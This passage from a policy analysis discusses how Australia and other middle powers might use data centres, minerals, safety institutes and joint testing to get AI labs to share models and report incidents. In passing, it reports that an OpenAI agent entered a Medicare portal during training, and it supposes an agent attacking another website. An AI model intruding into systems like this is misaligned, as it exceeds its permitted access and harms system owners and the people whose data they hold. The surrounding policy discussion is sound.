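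Vernon's kind of pressure is harder to apply to OpenAI's project because it is structured differently. OpenAI has a A$7 billion partnership with NEXTDC, an Australian data centre company. According to Merchant, NEXTDC owns the facility, and OpenAI's models reach customers through Microsoft's cloud equipment. If the government imposed harsh conditions on the site after construction, an Australian company would have its money stuck in the building. OpenAI might lose capacity or have to renegotiate a contract, but it could move its models to other machines.

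### Whether the conditions cover AI safety

The binding conditions that the government announced for data centres in July cover electricity, water and location. None of these conditions would make a lab share a model for testing or report that a model had misbehaved. The government also plans to add rules on copyright. According to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the government says its standards will be the first in the world to bring economic, social, national security and environmental matters into one framework. "National security" could include the safety of models, but it could equally mean protecting Australian data from spies.

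Safety entered the discussion later. The duties Albanese announced in November would apply to companies that do business in Australia, so the government does not need a data centre there to impose them.

Australian law already makes data centre operators report serious security incidents and lets the government intervene in them. These rules are meant to protect the facility and the services that depend on it, so if an AI agent inside a well-run data centre attacked someone else's website, the operator might not have to report it.

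A data centre could help with safety if a lab trained its models there. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal during internal training, and Australia's new rules may not cover training abroad. A training run on Australian machines would fall much more clearly under Australian law. The government could approve a large training site on condition that the lab promptly reports incidents during training and lets Australia's safety institute examine the finished model. It would have to set these terms before approving the site, because a lab that disliked terms imposed later could move its next training run to another country.

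Australia's new AI office will both design the standards and "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Both tasks are legitimate, but an official who has to attract training sites may hesitate to add a condition that the labs oppose.

*Australia's AI Strategy Is Australia* suggests also using the approval process to make every large project reserve some computing power for Australian users or pay into a national fund. Australia's safety institute could use some of that computing power to test models that anyone can download, since sending a model thousands of prompts takes many processors. But computing power alone would not give the institute access to an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

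### Merchant's case for managed dependence

Merchant argues that Australia cannot free itself from American AI and should bargain for better terms. Even A$5 billion would buy only a national model well behind the frontier. Importing American models is cheaper while they are available, and the national model would be too weak to replace them if Washington cut them off. Merchant instead proposes "managed dependence", in which Australia would seek access to everything that Americans can use at home, and reliable American computing services inside Australia for sensitive work.

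Australia would negotiate on three levels. It would seek a technology agreement with the US government that exempts Australia from export controls on AI models. It already has licence-free defence trade under AUKUS, its defence pact with the United States and Britain. It would seek memoranda in which the labs commit to providing new models on time and at full capability, including on classified government systems. It would offer the big cloud companies favourable planning and grid conditions in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price.

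To get such promises, Australia needs something the United States values. Merchant sets three tests for a useful asset: the AI industry cannot work without it, the United States cannot design around it, and few other countries can supply it. A less friendly country would also need to be able to withhold the asset. Merchant thinks threatening to withhold it would make no sense for Australia, which Washington values as a trusted ally. Australia would instead gain "cooperative leverage" by becoming too useful to cut off.

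| Asset | Need for it | Australia's share or advantage | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed minerals | Magnets, chips and batteries depend on them | About 68% of projected 2030 supply outside China of two rare earths used in magnets; 32% of gallium, or 55% with a second plant | Access, through an agreement with Washington |
| Data centres that run models | Every answer from a model uses computing power | Large but not scarce: US$16.5 billion in disclosed commitments, against US$36.2 billion in India and US$18.1 billion in Japan | Investment and reliable service |
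| Data centres that train models | Developers need more power than the US grid can quickly supply | Land, sunlight and close security ties; Canada is the nearest rival | Access; incident reports too, if Australia made them a condition |
| General model testing | Governments need to know the risks | Little, since ten governments now have testing bodies | Some cooperation on methods |
| National security testing | Testers may need secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | Membership of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries | Access and joint safety tests |

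Merchant concludes that none of these assets yet gives Australia the leverage it needs. The rare earths neodymium and praseodymium, which are used in magnets, come closest. A critical minerals agreement helped bring the US government into talks on technology in October 2025, but a magnet shortage would give a lab little reason to hand over its incident records.

Most of the plan would improve access without improving safety. American customers normally get each model after release, so a promise that Australians will get it at the same time would not give them early access. Of the terms Merchant wants from the labs, only a joint commitment to national security testing would clearly help find dangerous flaws.

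Hosting training might even make a safety demand harder to enforce. Merchant says the United States would need to trust Australia not to use its legal power over the machines against American interests. If Australia tried to stop a training run it considered unsafe, the lab and the White House could both accuse it of breaking that trust. Australia would need to get a safety condition agreed in advance, so that enforcing it did not look like a breach of trust.

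### The objection that negotiated access is still dependence

Two months before Merchant's report, The Strategist criticised a similar idea from another Australian think tank, the Tech Policy Design Institute. It starts from the American directive of June 2026, which removed two models at once. A customer who negotiates better terms can prepare for higher prices or slower service, but not for a supplier's government cutting off access within hours. The Strategist argues that minerals and data centres are valuable but do not force a country that controls the best models to give anything in return. It wants Australia to decide which capabilities it must control itself and build those at home.

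Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, makes a related attack on proposals for Europe, including Leicht's. Caffarra argues that if Europe ties its industry to American labs, they will be able to capture it more easily, and that offering permits, cheap energy and tax breaks in exchange for access would use up its advantages.

Merchant accepts part of this criticism, since the report says a signed agreement lasts only as long as the interest behind it. Washington had tied its technology agreement with Britain to unrelated trade issues and could suspend it to punish Britain. Merchant therefore wants an Australian agreement to stand alone, and expects public ties to make a cut-off politically damaging. Nobody has tested this against an administration that thinks its security is at risk. Britain had closer ties to the labs than Australia does, but those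 ties did not protect it in June.

The critics' alternative, a domestic model, is harder to defend. Merchant cites an estimate of about US$500 billion for developing a frontier model, well over a hundred times the cost of the proposed Australian programme. A domestic model could keep essential services running during a cut-off, but it would not match the American models that attackers might use. Australia would probably do best to build modest backups for essential services and bargain for the rest. Neither approach gives it a say in how the labs train their models, so it would need to ask for safety terms separately.

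### What skilled testers can offer

Testing skill has a better record of improving safety than land or minerals, because the labs have fixed flaws that government testers found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help. They also think UK AISI needs to prove its worth beyond its relationships with frontier labs. An institute that can test only what the labs choose to share would have little work if they stopped sharing.

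Merchant proposes that Australia's small institute concentrate on national security. It could work with the Australian Signals Directorate, which is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years on a programme to expand its cyber capabilities. People who can break into foreign networks already have many of the skills needed to test whether a model can do so. Some of the programme's work takes place below the top-secret level, which would make it easier for the institute's staff to take part.

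The institute could also bring Five Eyes countries together to test models from rivals such as China, beginning with the cyber risks of major open models, which testers can download without asking a lab. This would give Australia useful warnings and something to trade with Washington. But an institute that spent most of its time on Chinese models would learn less about American agents, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal. It might also miss harms outside national security.

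Testing skill cannot force a lab to cooperate, and it gives the most leverage when testers are looking for flaws that the lab wants to find. A lab has much less to gain from helping a tester show that its training methods are reckless.

### The network of safety institutes

The safety institutes can already work together through an international network, which governments agreed to form at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November. They include Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, as well as Britain and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that emphasises technical work.

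In a joint test, institutes in several countries put similar questions or tasks to the same model and compare their methods and results. The first round, in 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. The tests covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. The second examined safeguards in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Kiswahili. The third, in 2025, examined AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

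Institutes learn to trust each other's results through these exercises. For example, if Korean testers score an answer as dangerous and an automated grader scores it as safe, the other institutes learn not to rely on that grader for answers in Korean. A small institute can also join a larger study than it could run alone. But testing a public model does not require early access, so the rounds are little evidence of whether labs would share unreleased models with the whole group.

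The network's members could also answer the labs' complaint about repeated tests by offering to accept one thorough test of each shared risk in return for early access. They would first have to agree on who may see the full results, and labs worried about leaks might insist on a smaller group.

Britain and Canada are working on parts of this arrangement. According to the Cabinet Office, they agreed in October 2026 to develop compatible security standards, hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, and use Five Eyes channels for sensitive information. They will also explore coordinated tests. Neither government announced that any lab had agreed to share models with both institutes.

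Using the network to put pressure on American companies would be awkward, because the United States is a member. Chatham House points out that the network "is not designed for political action". Its members may agree on how to measure a risk but not on what to do if a lab refuses to let them measure it. A smaller group of middle powers could more easily make a joint demand.

### Proposals for joint action

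Chatham House wants the institutes to build on this network to prepare for crises. They would share warnings about AI cyber threats and support teams that can help across borders. Governments and companies would also form groups to exchange information about risks, as the cybersecurity industry does. Chatham House argues that governments negotiating together can appeal to the labs' need for customers' trust and their desire to avoid a disaster that disrupts everyone. Joint negotiation could plausibly get labs to report incidents faster, because a lab that gave no warning would have to explain why to several governments at once.

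Proposals built on economic strength seem less promising for safety. Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast AI improves and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the US government will be able to restrict access to the best models and will have reason to do so. They find that control of an essential part of the AI supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful in the ones that are worst for middle powers. A country with such control might keep its access in a crisis, but it would probably not risk that access to obtain a few more weeks of testing.

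Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool computing power, major training runs and other resources that are too expensive for each to develop separately. Each would keep control of how its own companies and public services use the results. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to shared projects and open their tenders to each other's suppliers. EU public bodies alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, though only a little of that is AI.

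This plan is meant to strengthen robotics and industrial AI and reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies. The same purchasing rules could include safety terms. If Japan, South Korea and the EU all refused to buy agents from labs that did not report serious incidents, those labs would lose public-sector customers in three large markets. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, since a hospital might have no good substitute. It would also have little effect on a lab that sold mainly to private companies.

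Brookings compares two earlier European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus had capital, a company responsible for delivering aircraft, and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European data and cloud system, had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Cooperation between safety institutes currently looks more like Gaia-X. It produces useful standards, but no member has promised to stop buying from a lab that refuses a test.

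Joint action could also draw retaliation from Washington. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The letter would tell them that signing Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The most likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings warns that the wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. Sharing test methods and incident reports would be much easier to defend than a rival programme of chips and models.

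Britain is the most obvious country to lead on safety because it has the most experienced institute and has helped other countries build theirs. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, October 2026) says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. But Britain's own early access depends on American consent, so it may avoid leading a group that annoys the White House.

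Britain will have a larger forum in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, but adds that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Middle powers can prepare a proposal without either country, but on their own they can bind the companies that train the most capable models only if those companies have enough to lose in middle-power markets.

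### Whether competition for investment weakens joint action

Countries that cooperate on safety also compete for the labs' money. Merchant urges Australia to secure training sites before other countries do, and names Canada as its closest rival. Australia had signed an AI safety agreement with Canada five months earlier. European governments still argue over where to put computing centres, whose national company should lead, and who will get the jobs, according to Brookings.

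Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries compete for a data centre worth $10 billion to the winner. Each wants the lab to promise early access to its models in return for a site, and values that promise at $4 billion. If both insist on the promise, each has an even chance of getting the site and the promise, worth $7 billion on average. If both drop the demand, each has an even chance of getting the site alone, worth $5 billion on average. If only one drops it, that country gets the site, worth $10 billion, and the other gets nothing. Each country is therefore better off dropping the demand whatever the other does, so both end up with an average of $5 billion instead of $7 billion.

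This reasoning applies only when the demand is burdensome enough to change where the lab builds. According to Merchant, American companies choose sites mainly by how quickly they can get reliable electricity, and in Virginia the wait for a grid connection is four to seven years. A lab would hardly give up a site with power available next year to avoid sending incident reports, but it might well do so to avoid a rule that let the host delay its launches.

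Britain, Canada and Australia compete for AI companies, but they still work together on safety when it requires little of them. All three have signed safety agreements with one another. Canada did not have to turn away a data centre to sign its agreements or to take two further steps in September 2026. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models.

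Competition for offices probably matters even less. Anthropic opened five in Asia-Pacific in under a year, so one country could get an office without another losing out. Large training sites are scarcer, and rival hosts will be more tempted to drop their demands to get one. Australia, Canada and Japan could reduce that temptation by agreeing on the same incident-reporting clause for every large data centre before any of them approves the next one.
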